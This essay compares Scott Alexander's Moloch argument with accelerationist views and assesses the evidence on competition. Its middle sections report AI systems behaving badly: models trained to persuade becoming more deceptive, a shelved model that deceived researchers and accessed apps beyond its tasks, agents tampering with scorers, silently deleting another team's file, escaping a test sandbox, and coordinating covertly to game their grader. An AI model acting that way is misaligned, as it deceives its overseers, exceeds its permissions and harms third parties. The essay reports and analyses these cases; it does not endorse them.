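Alexander and the founders both discuss competition between governments. In his essay, states and cities attract businesses by lowering taxes and loosening regulations. Their rivals must do the same or lose revenue and jobs, until all of them have minimal taxes and rules. In the *Notes*, the founders hope for an "archipelago" of network states, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's term for communities that organize online and then acquire territory. They expect these states to compete for members and capital and to converge on "several viable models" of good organization.

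Alexander had described an archipelago of his own less than two months before the Moloch essay. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals a chain of unknown islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a community. Conservative Christians, feminists, libertarians and people trying to lose weight all set up places with rules that suit them. Alexander considers this a liberal utopia, partly because people can respond to oppression by leaving.

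But his archipelago has a central government, UniGov, with an army. It forbids communities to attack one another and stops them from harming outsiders, for instance by emitting too much carbon. It also guarantees that anyone can leave. If a daughter in the Christian community is an atheist and a lesbian, she can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to a community she prefers. Every child takes a class about the other communities, and the capital accepts anyone who wants to come. UniGov charges extra tax to parents who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away once their children have grown up.

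Each of these powers corrects a way in which competition between communities can go wrong. Harm to outsiders is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose two towns compete for a factory whose smoke does $5 million of damage a year. A filter would prevent the damage and cost the factory $3 million. If all the smoke stays in town, the town does better to require the filter and cut the factory's taxes by $3 million. But if $4 million of the damage falls on people across the border, dropping the requirement costs the town only $1 million, so it will drop it, even though the smoke does more harm than the filter costs. Competition gives the factory a better deal in both cases, but it makes the region worse off only in the second.

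Lower taxes can also be good or bad. If two identical towns bid for the factory, they may cut its taxes until it pays only for the public services it uses. That helps residents if officials were wasting the extra revenue, and hurts them if it was paying for schools.

Alexander describes businesses that leave, whereas the founders also expect members to leave. This difference matters because governments have a reason to please companies at families' expense when companies can move easily and families can't. A town that ruins its schools to please a factory will lose residents if families can move too.

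Economists call this kind of competition for residents the Tiebout model, after Charles Tiebout, who proposed it in 1956. *Tiebout Model* explains that it assumes moving is free, people know what each place offers, there are many places to choose from, and no place's policies affect outsiders. In reality, people have jobs they can't take with them, know little about other towns, or can't find housing there. In *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, Bryan Caplan says the model is appealing because it assumes many residents, many localities and low moving costs, but he rejects it as unrealistic. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) calls it pointless to argue about whether the model is true, because its conditions are never fully met. It is more useful to ask when people's ability to move puts real pressure on governments.

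Free movement can even leave the average household worse off. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, modeled a metropolitan area where households choose among towns with different schools and taxes, and compared it with the same area under a single government. In their model, competition produces a gain equal to 2.67 percent of average income if each town charges every household a fixed fee. If towns tax property instead, as American towns do, the average household ends up slightly worse off than under one government.

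The reason is that poorer households can buy small houses in rich towns. Suppose nine families each pay $10,000 in property tax for their town's schools. A tenth family moves into a small house and pays $3,000. The town now has $93,000 for ten families, or $9,300 each, so the newcomers receive $6,300 more than they pay and every other family loses $700. When Calabrese and colleagues kept the property taxes but assigned households to the towns where they would live under fixed fees, they recovered 80 percent of the possible gain. Adding more towns, up to a hundred, didn't solve the problem. Their model shows that many competitors and free movement don't guarantee a good result. It doesn't show that local government is a mistake, because it leaves out some possible benefits of competition, such as less wasteful officials.

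A network state could avoid this problem by charging a membership fee and turning away those who don't pay. That is close to the version of the model in which competition works. But if every state did this, people without money might not be admitted anywhere, so Alexander's archipelago needs a capital that is open to everyone.

If UniGov existed, Alexander would expect roughly what the founders expect. They disagree about whether competing states will behave well without a stronger power above them. The founders introduce their idea with the words "if code is law", and software might collect a fee or enforce a contract between members, but it is much harder to see how it could stop smoke at a border or defeat an army. Research that Ricón cites on pollution and labor suggests that how well states behave may also depend on the kind of rule. The founders could disagree with Alexander about all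 this without valuing anything that he doesn't.

### Whether unconscious minds would lose

Alexander fears that competing minds might eventually give up consciousness because it slows them down. In the *Notes*, the founders say there is "no need to worry" about intelligent "zombies", minds that think but experience nothing. They expect conscious minds to outcompete zombies. The two sides disagree here about what will happen, and someone could accept either prediction regardless of how much they value consciousness.

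The founders give little argument for their prediction, and it fits awkwardly with their suggestion that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain threshold. If consciousness always appears at that point, highly intelligent zombies cannot exist, and conscious minds have none to outcompete. If such zombies can exist, the founders need to explain why they would lose, since a zombie that gathered energy and solved problems just as well as a conscious mind would be at no disadvantage, thermodynamic or otherwise.

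They could repair the argument by claiming that consciousness serves a useful function that an unconscious mind would need more resources to perform. The best support for this is that evolution produced conscious animals, perhaps because awareness helped them plan or understand one another. But evolution had to use cells and modify existing bodies. Birds fly by flapping their wings, and engineers found another way to fly. Consciousness might likewise be the most efficient way for an animal to think but not for a machine.

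Carlsmith compares the danger to a demanding job that gives employees only as much vacation as keeps them productive. If employers could find workers who never needed a vacation, they would stop offering it, and consciousness might disappear in the same way. But he treats this as an open question. Successful competitors would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model the world and itself is conscious to some degree, even the harshest competition would leave many conscious minds. He is more doubtful that pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak would survive. The founders' prediction could therefore be true even if most of the losses Alexander lists occurred.

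The prediction also assumes that machines can be conscious. In the interview with Forethought, Carlsmith gives an argument that they can. Suppose you discovered that your brain was a computer made of gold, and someone built a silver copy that ran the same program. The copy would behave as you do and say it was conscious. Nothing in the program checks whether the computer is gold, so it would be strange if only the gold one were right. Carlsmith finds this convincing, but he warns that a real brain may not be a computer in this sense. Brain cells rely on particular molecules for their energy, for example, and it may be impossible to replace these one at a time without changing how everything else works. If machines can't be conscious, any machines that win the competition will be unconscious, however useful consciousness is to animals.

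Experiments could test part of the founders' prediction. According to one theory, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to all its parts through a "global workspace". Engineers could build two similar AI systems, only one with such a workspace, and measure which solves more problems for the same amount of energy. If the system without it did consistently better, that would count against the prediction, provided the theory is correct. Nobody can yet check the theory by observing a machine's experience directly.

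The founders want the "light of consciousness" to spread to the stars, so it should matter to them whether the winners are conscious. Anyone who supports acceleration to spread consciousness would have reason to oppose it if they learned that the winners would be zombies.

### Three kinds of accelerationist

Carlsmith's 2024 essay describes several positions that people call accelerationism. Some supporters like technology and growth and have seen no convincing evidence that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Others expect the techno-capital machine to produce a flourishing world of conscious beings without wiping out humanity, and they trust decentralized decisions more than central ones. A few support power and competition whatever the outcome. Carlsmith associates this last position with Land, though he doesn't claim to know Land's work deeply. His impression is that very few others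 would accept it.

Supporters who doubt the danger can share all of Alexander's values. A commenter on *What is up with e/acc* describes some who think AI is unlikely to destroy humanity but fear that their political opponents will use regulation to control it and stay in power forever. They would accept doubling the first risk to halve the second. Suppose they put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 2 percent and the chance of permanent political control at 20 percent. The trade changes these to 4 and 10 percent, so the total chance of disaster falls from 22 percent to 14. If both chances start at 20 percent, the same trade raises the total from 40 percent to 50.

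The bargain reduces the total risk whenever political control is more than twice as likely as destruction. That condition treats the two disasters as equally bad, which is a value judgment. Someone who considered extinction ten times as bad would accept the bargain only if political control were more than twenty times as likely. But two people who weigh the disasters the same way can still disagree about the bargain if they estimate the chances differently. Alexander also recognizes both dangers, writing that central control risks producing a Stalin, while a world with no central authority is stuck in every trap that competition creates.

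Supporters who expect flourishing also disagree with Alexander about the facts. They think competition will keep serving people, or will at least produce minds worth having, while he thinks it probably won't. So the strong form of the agreement claim fails for these supporters, as it does for those who doubt the danger.

The view that the two camps value the same process differently can fit only people who would support the process even if Alexander were right about where it leads. They must also accept his forecast, and Land, who doesn't believe in the paper-clip ending, accepts only part of it. Carlsmith suggests a harsh test for identifying such people, which is to ask what they would think if the Nazis turned out to be the strongest competitors. Anyone who answers that the Nazis would never win is making a prediction, and anyone who answers that strength would then be bad has a standard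 other than winning. Only a person who would support the Nazis because they had won believes that strength is good whatever it leads to. Carlsmith finds that casual admirers of Land's ideas often don't distinguish this belief from the claim that strength leads to good things.

Andreessen clearly doesn't hold the extreme position, since he praises the techno-capital machine for serving people. The founders are harder to place. Carlsmith concludes that Jezos looks to thermodynamics for moral guidance as well as for a prediction about how the universe will develop. The founders' talk of following the "will of the universe" supports this reading. But their reassurance about zombies suggests that they don't hold the extreme position, because someone who would back any winner would have no reason to care whether the winner was conscious.

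## Evidence on whether winning still requires serving people

Most accelerationists would have reason to change sides if companies and states could win without serving people. Alexander expects technology to keep creating ways to do this. Andreessen expects winning to keep depending on serving people, because buyers can refuse a bad deal and will always want more. The founders of e/acc expect resources to go to whatever is useful to civilization, but they don't promise that civilization will always consist of people. Evidence about how well competition serves people is therefore mainly relevant to the dispute between Alexander and Andreessen.

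The long rise in living standards doesn't show which of the two views is right, since under both, competition should serve people as long as firms need human workers and customers. Better evidence would come from competitors who have found a new way to win, or who have to choose between winning and protecting someone. Who that someone is also matters, because Andreessen's point that buyers can refuse to buy applies only to customers.

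### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* comes closest to a direct test. El and Zou trained two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement based on a real candidate's biography, and in the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

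GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. The two biographies that El and Zou reprint describe film characters: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each simulated person read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The first trained them to write more like the message that most of the audience had chosen. The second also trained them to predict the audience's comments. Both made the models write more of whatever persuaded the audience, so the experiment is a small case of competitive optimization.

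Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the training had made no difference, so El and Zou measured the gain in percentage points above 50. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the messages for misconduct. In sales, this meant misrepresentation, or claims that US consumer law might treat as unfair or deceptive. In the other two tasks, it meant disinformation, which El and Zou defined as any number that wasn't in the source.

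| Task and model | Trained on | Gain in win rate | Messages with misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 0.1 points | 0.9%, then 1.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices and comments | 0.5 points | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 6.3 points | 2.3%, then 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 5.9 points | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 2.4 points | 5.7%, then 7.0% |
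| Elections, Qwen | Choices and comments | 3.0 points | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 4.2 points | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 4.9 points | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 5.4 points | 1.7%, then 4.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.5 points | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices | 2.8 points | 7.8%, then 6.6% |
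| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 2.4 points | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

Misconduct rose everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, where it fell. The share of campaign statements containing populist phrases such as "fight for the people" rose from about 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to about 25 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common but stayed below 2 percent.

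The abstract pairs some gains with harms that came from a different model or training method. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain came from training on choices alone, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise came from training on comments as well. The election figures pair Llama's gain with Qwen's harm. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 percent gain and 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

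These large percentages also describe rare events. With the 14.0 percent rise, Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, and with the 188.6 percent rise, Qwen went from about 17 inaccurate posts to about 49. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 sampled messages. But if GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors would account for all the misconduct it found in the untrained Qwen's pitches, and the sample was too small to rule out that error rate.

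Deception also can't explain most of the gain in sales. After training on choices, 2.4 percent of Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if every one of them had won the whole audience, and the honest pitches had only tied with the untrained model's, Llama would have gained 1.2 points. It gained 6.3. Mild exaggeration may explain some of the rest. In pitches for a watch case, one trained model added that the materials were "high-quality" and another made up that they were silicone. But most of the gain probably came from honest pitches that the audience found more appealing, which is how Andreessen thinks competition works.

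Qwen's results in sales are more worrying because its misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 percent while its win rate hardly changed. Dishonesty that doesn't help a model win isn't a bargain with Moloch, and it may be a side effect of the training itself, which can weaken a model's earlier habits whatever the new examples contain. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so their experiment can't separate the effect of competing from the effect of further training. They could have checked this by training other copies of the models on randomly chosen messages.

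### What the simulated customers could not do

A real customer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can return it, write an angry review or complain to a regulator. The simulated customers chose once, based on the pitch, and never received a product, so they had no way to find out that the pitch was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might punish a model for making things up. Their experiment therefore left out most of what Andreessen relies on, and it resembles the case of coffee growers using a pesticide that customers can't detect. It supports Alexander's claim about that case, but not his forecast that such cases will become typical.

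El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Of 925 answers, 520, or 56.2 percent, favored the trained model, close to its result with the simulated audience. But only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so the 49 pairs probably included just one or two of its misleading pitches. The result is good evidence that people liked the trained model's writing, but almost no evidence about whether they would reward it for lying. It is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because El and Zou treated all 925 answers as independent, though each participant gave about 24 of them.

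The choice of audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, income, education and place of residence instead of a biography. The models' gains were mostly larger than before. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent on average and populist language by 19 percent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6 percent. The same competitive pressure had such different effects with two simulated audiences that its effects with a real one are hard to predict.

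If people let AI assistants do their shopping, simulated customers would become more realistic, because a sales model would have to persuade another model, as it did in the experiment. This could weaken the link between winning sales and serving people, since a seller might find phrases that work on the assistant but have nothing to do with what its owner wants. But an assistant can also compare a thousand products and read every review before choosing, which could make the link stronger.

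When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's service, the company's system accepted the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election task as unsafe. This unplanned restraint on competition came from a rule, and the model's audience had no part in the decision.

### Institutions that no longer need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitors could do without their customers, not just fool them as in El and Zou's study. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

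In the American economy, winning is closely connected to serving people. About 60 percent of output has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore pay people for their work and then compete to get the money back by selling them things they want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this circle gradually. Companies that keep human employees, or that make their AI systems wait for human approval, lose to companies that don't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies gain less by pleasing them. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. None of this requires an AI system to rebel or want power. The argument extends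 Alexander's example of the coffee-picking robot to every job, including those in the army and the civil service. Even the cruelest regimes of the past needed people to grow food and carry weapons, and they eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a regime with machines to do this work might not collapse.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's income only doubles, because AI companies mostly trade with one another. People can then buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy, they can afford only a fifth as much of it. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people still live well but no longer direct the economy, and absolute disempowerment when they can't afford food, energy or somewhere to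 live.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains an argument and very little measurement. A century of automation did not reduce labor's share of income, which counts somewhat against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to other work, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. That is plausible, and it makes labor's share a useful indicator. If the share stays near 60 percent while AI takes over much of what employees now do, Andreessen's view of work will look much stronger. If it falls steadily, he will have been wrong about work, but companies may still serve people for other reasons.

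### Ownership, votes and law

Winning doesn't have to depend on people's work for it to require serving them. Companies compete to sell retired people holidays and hearing aids because retirees have pensions and savings, and politicians court them because they vote. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, or received an income from taxes on those companies, firms would still have to please human customers even if no human had a job. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but doubt that these would keep people in control.

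One reason for doubt is that today's retirees live in societies that still need workers, and those workers expect to retire one day. If everybody were retired, nobody could go on strike, and their property and votes would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, while oil money helps the Saudi royal family rule without an elected parliament. The contrast suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they come first. It is weak evidence about AI, though, since both countries still need people to do most of the work.

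Competition could also reduce human ownership of companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. A company that owned itself in this way could reinvest all its profits, so it would outgrow a similar company that paid half of them to human shareholders. A law against self-owned companies would prevent this only if other countries passed it too or couldn't attract the companies that left.

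*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more hopeful about what institutions can do. It recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties, so that no one can easily seize control. It also warns that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI begins to improve very quickly. Laws take time, and AI might compress a century of technical progress into a decade. If the last century had moved at that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

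If ownership, votes and law do keep winning tied to serving people, Andreessen will be right that the techno-capital machine serves people but wrong that it does so because buyers are free to refuse. In an economy without human workers, people could buy things only if a law or a property right gave them an income, which competition alone would not provide.

### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

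AI developers already face choices between winning and protecting people. In the clearest case, competition from rivals led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the company had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, which didn't happen. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, which would make their competition a multipolar trap.

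Alexander would have predicted this, but it is also consistent with Andreessen's theory. The pledge mainly protected the public from catastrophes, while customers were paying for capable models. A company that drops a costly promise its customers don't pay for is responding to them as his theory says it should. The decision is therefore poor evidence about how well AI companies serve their customers, but better evidence that competition does little to protect everyone else, because they have no purchases to withhold.

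The case is also a mild one, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders still concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Their view has some basis, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May 2026, though a revision can also make a policy stricter. But Williams and Freund point out that such voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. While competition was weakening Anthropic's promise, legislators were turning similar promises into legal obligations that also bind its rivals.

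OpenAI's decision seven months later not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra seems to point the other way, because a company that would sacrifice anything to win would presumably have released it. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

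Andreessen can easily explain why OpenAI shelved the model. Few customers want an agent that lies to them and opens their apps without permission, so a company that sells one risks losing them. Alexander can explain the decision too, because OpenAI had room to be careful. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by mid-November, so shelving the model delayed it by only weeks. A harder test would be a model that served its buyers perfectly but endangered other people, at a time when holding it back would let a rival take the lead. Neither company's decision was such a test, although Anthropic changed its policy because it expected to face one.

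### Agents that cheat

One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It compares 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

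*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, four models with freely downloadable weights in 16.6 to 44.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

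The tracker's results don't fit a market that strongly rewards cheating, or one where customers always notice and punish it. If the market strongly rewarded cheating, developers that trained it out of their models would fall behind, and the survivors would cheat at similarly high rates. Instead, two of the leading companies have the lowest rates, so honesty is at least compatible with success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent, which also fits Andreessen's view that companies improve what customers care about. But models that cheat in half their runs are still on the market. If customers always noticed and punished cheating, models like Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose them, and cheating would become rare.

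Distinguishing between the two predictions would require measuring the covariance from the Price equation, in this case between how honest a model is and how fast its use grows. The tracker covers only honesty. If Gray Swan repeats the test for several years, comparing the results with the models' sales could show whether the market is selecting for honest agents or against them.

One of Gray Swan's examples shows why customers might not notice when an agent does harm. An agent asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The team that assigned the task got the space it wanted, and the harm fell on the other team. Customers have much less reason to punish an agent for cheating someone else on their behalf than for cheating them.

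The exact rates are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material the models were reading.

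Other evidence is less favorable to the leaders. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of the most advanced models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Faisal reports that in the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. The agents were competing for a high score and had found that they could get one without doing the work, so coupling failed inside a company's own test, before any customer could object.

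### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result.

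The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments took no further measures. The estimate fell to about 7 percent if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Because either outcome counted as a catastrophe, we can't tell from these estimates how many experts had mass death in mind and how many were thinking of an expensive accident.

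These figures are opinions, and they may be too high. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some experts volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

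The survey also asked about unsafe releases over five years, but Alexander and Andreessen disagree about whether competition will serve people in the long run. Two other risks in the survey are closer to that question. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentration of power at 18 percent, or 11 percent with pragmatic efforts to prevent it. For inequality and unemployment, they put the chance at 11 percent even with such efforts. So they thought these efforts would do more about the race between developers than about who ends up with the money and power.

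## What would make the outcome good or bad

Whether to welcome the outcome depends on a standard of value as well as on who ends up with the money and power. Writers in the two camps use at least four such standards.

The most familiar standard is the welfare of existing people. Andreessen appeals to it when he warns that slowing AI development will cause deaths. The survival of humanity is a different standard, because everyone alive today could have a long and happy life and still belong to the last generation. Erik Hoel defends this standard in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, and treats the preference for a recognizably human future as an axiom that doesn't follow from any other goal. People who care about conscious flourishing in any form want minds to exist that enjoy, love and wonder about things, whether those minds run on cells or silicon. Some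 people value intelligence or growth for its own sake, even if nobody feels the benefit.

Most of the writers mix these standards. In the Moloch essay, Alexander wants humans to run the universe, but he would settle for something that respects humans or gets along with them. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of e/acc want both to spread consciousness to the stars and to build "greater and smarter civilizations", but they don't say which matters more if the two conflict. Land cares about intelligence and hardly considers human welfare.

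Guillaume Verdon, the founder who posts as Beff Jezos, has used nearly all of these standards. In Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a podcast interview from December 2023, he spoke of "the preciousness of consciousness" and of a responsibility to the future humans a larger civilization could support. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics and that capturing free energy is a better measure of progress than pleasure. He called more intelligence "the ultimate good". But he also promised Hsu's listeners longer, healthier lives and said he wanted to avoid unnecessary suffering along the way.

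Even growth and intelligence can move in opposite directions. Verdon calculates a civilization's intelligence by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. If engineers made computers 10,000 times more efficient and civilization then captured and used 99 percent less energy, its intelligence would still rise a hundredfold. Verdon hopes to increase both, so he hasn't had to choose between them.

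### Four futures

Thought experiments can show where the two sides' standards differ if they fix the facts in advance, so that nobody can avoid a hard case by saying it won't happen. The table gives each side's verdict on four imagined futures. Where a writer has not discussed a future, the entry gives the verdict his stated values suggest.

| Future | Alexander | Andreessen | Founders of e/acc | Land |
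|---|---|---|---|---|
| A growing economy with no conscious beings | Bad, perhaps a total loss | Not discussed; bad by his standard | They only predict it won't happen; Verdon's energy measure would rate it highly | Not discussed; probably good if it goes on thinking |
| Flourishing non-human successors, humans gone | Acceptable on some conditions | Not discussed; bad by his standard | Acceptable | Good |
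| Comfortable humans under permanent central control | Good if the controller shares human values | Bad | Bad | Not discussed; probably bad |
| Prosperous humans in open competition | Good, if it could last | Good | Good | Of little value in itself |

### An economy with nobody in it

The first future is Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", which Alexander quoted on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. It is a society containing structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but none of them is conscious and nothing that happens to them matters morally. The society produces economic miracles "with nobody there to benefit".

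Alexander gave a simple version two years later in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys the robots to mine ore and make steel. The two could go on trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either. If each robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 11 tons before it wears out, the economy grows by 10 percent with each generation of robots. After fifty generations it is about 117 times as large, though neither company has made anything for consumers.

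This economy does very well by some measures. Hsu suggested to Verdon that visiting aliens might judge a civilization by the energy it harnesses, for example by whether it had captured half its sun's output, and Verdon agreed that this was what e/acc wanted. Verdon uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations this way. A common version gives a score of (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is the power a civilization uses in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and scores roughly 0.73. If the robots and steelworks captured half the sun's output, they would score about 2.03, whether or not anyone was conscious.

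Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that the permanent loss of consciousness would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". Andreessen doesn't discuss the case, but he values the machine because it serves people, and that reason wouldn't apply if there were nobody left to serve. The founders only forecast that conscious minds would win, though offering this as reassurance implies that a future without such minds would be bad.

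An accelerationist who rejects this future therefore shares a value with Alexander, though they may still disagree about the factual question of whether competition leads there. An accelerationist who accepts this future, knowing that nobody will ever feel or enjoy anything again, has different values from Alexander, and no discovery about markets or machines would resolve their disagreement. Verdon's earlier remarks about consciousness put him in the first group, but his measure of progress suggests the second. He could reconcile the remarks with the measure by counting only energy that conscious beings use, but growth would then be worth having because of consciousness rather than energy.

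Land's position is less clear than it first appears. Two companies endlessly trading robots for steel might bore him as much as the machine whose only goal was to have its button pressed. But if the economy kept getting more intelligent, his argument for the will-to-think would not require the economy to feel anything.

The 2014 post also shows how little Alexander's standard depends on human ancestry. He expected total competition to produce agents that act almost entirely on reflex, since any that stopped to do something else would lose. But he saw "a very faint glimmer of hope" that patterns in the activity of trillions of such agents might copy themselves, evolve and eventually become conscious, with the economy as their physics. Self-copying structures can also form in Conway's *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that obeys a few simple rules.

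Alexander labeled most of this crackpottery. A reader objected that if competition eliminates minds among small agents, it should eliminate them among large patterns for the same reason. That seems right unless something at the larger scale makes consciousness useful. But his hope still shows a good deal about what he values. He was glad that these beings might exist, though they would have no human genes, bodies or history, and he guessed that their lives would probably be a lot like ours.

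### Successors after humanity

Alexander used to think an unbridgeable difference in values separated e/acc from people like himself. By January 2024 he had changed his mind, because he could think of stories that would put him on either side. In his optimistic story, humans and AIs live peacefully, and some of them merge. The machines and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to one another. The successors remember humanity fondly and still make art, though it would be as hard for us to follow as *Ulysses* would be for a caveman.

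He would accept successors more readily if they were conscious and if there were many distinct individuals rather than one enormous mind. He also hopes they would care about art, philosophy and science, whereas a paperclip maximizer would study physics but have no use for music.

The founders of e/acc can accept the optimistic story too, since they have no particular allegiance to biology. Andreessen, the investor who made their movement respectable, doesn't discuss this story. But he hopes for 50 billion people or more, so a galaxy without people would be a failure by his standard, however happy its inhabitants. Hoel's axiom also rules it out. Alexander is therefore closer to the founders than to Andreessen on this future.

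Verdon and Alexander differ more over how likely it is that people will become part of what replaces them. Verdon told Fridman that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI, and he doubted that AI alone would outcompete the combination. Alexander expects that it would. He writes that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, human grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but that the human now adds nothing. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may be useful for longer in work where someone has to decide what is worth doing. But people who want to be part of the next million years would need the partnership to last far longer than it did in chess.

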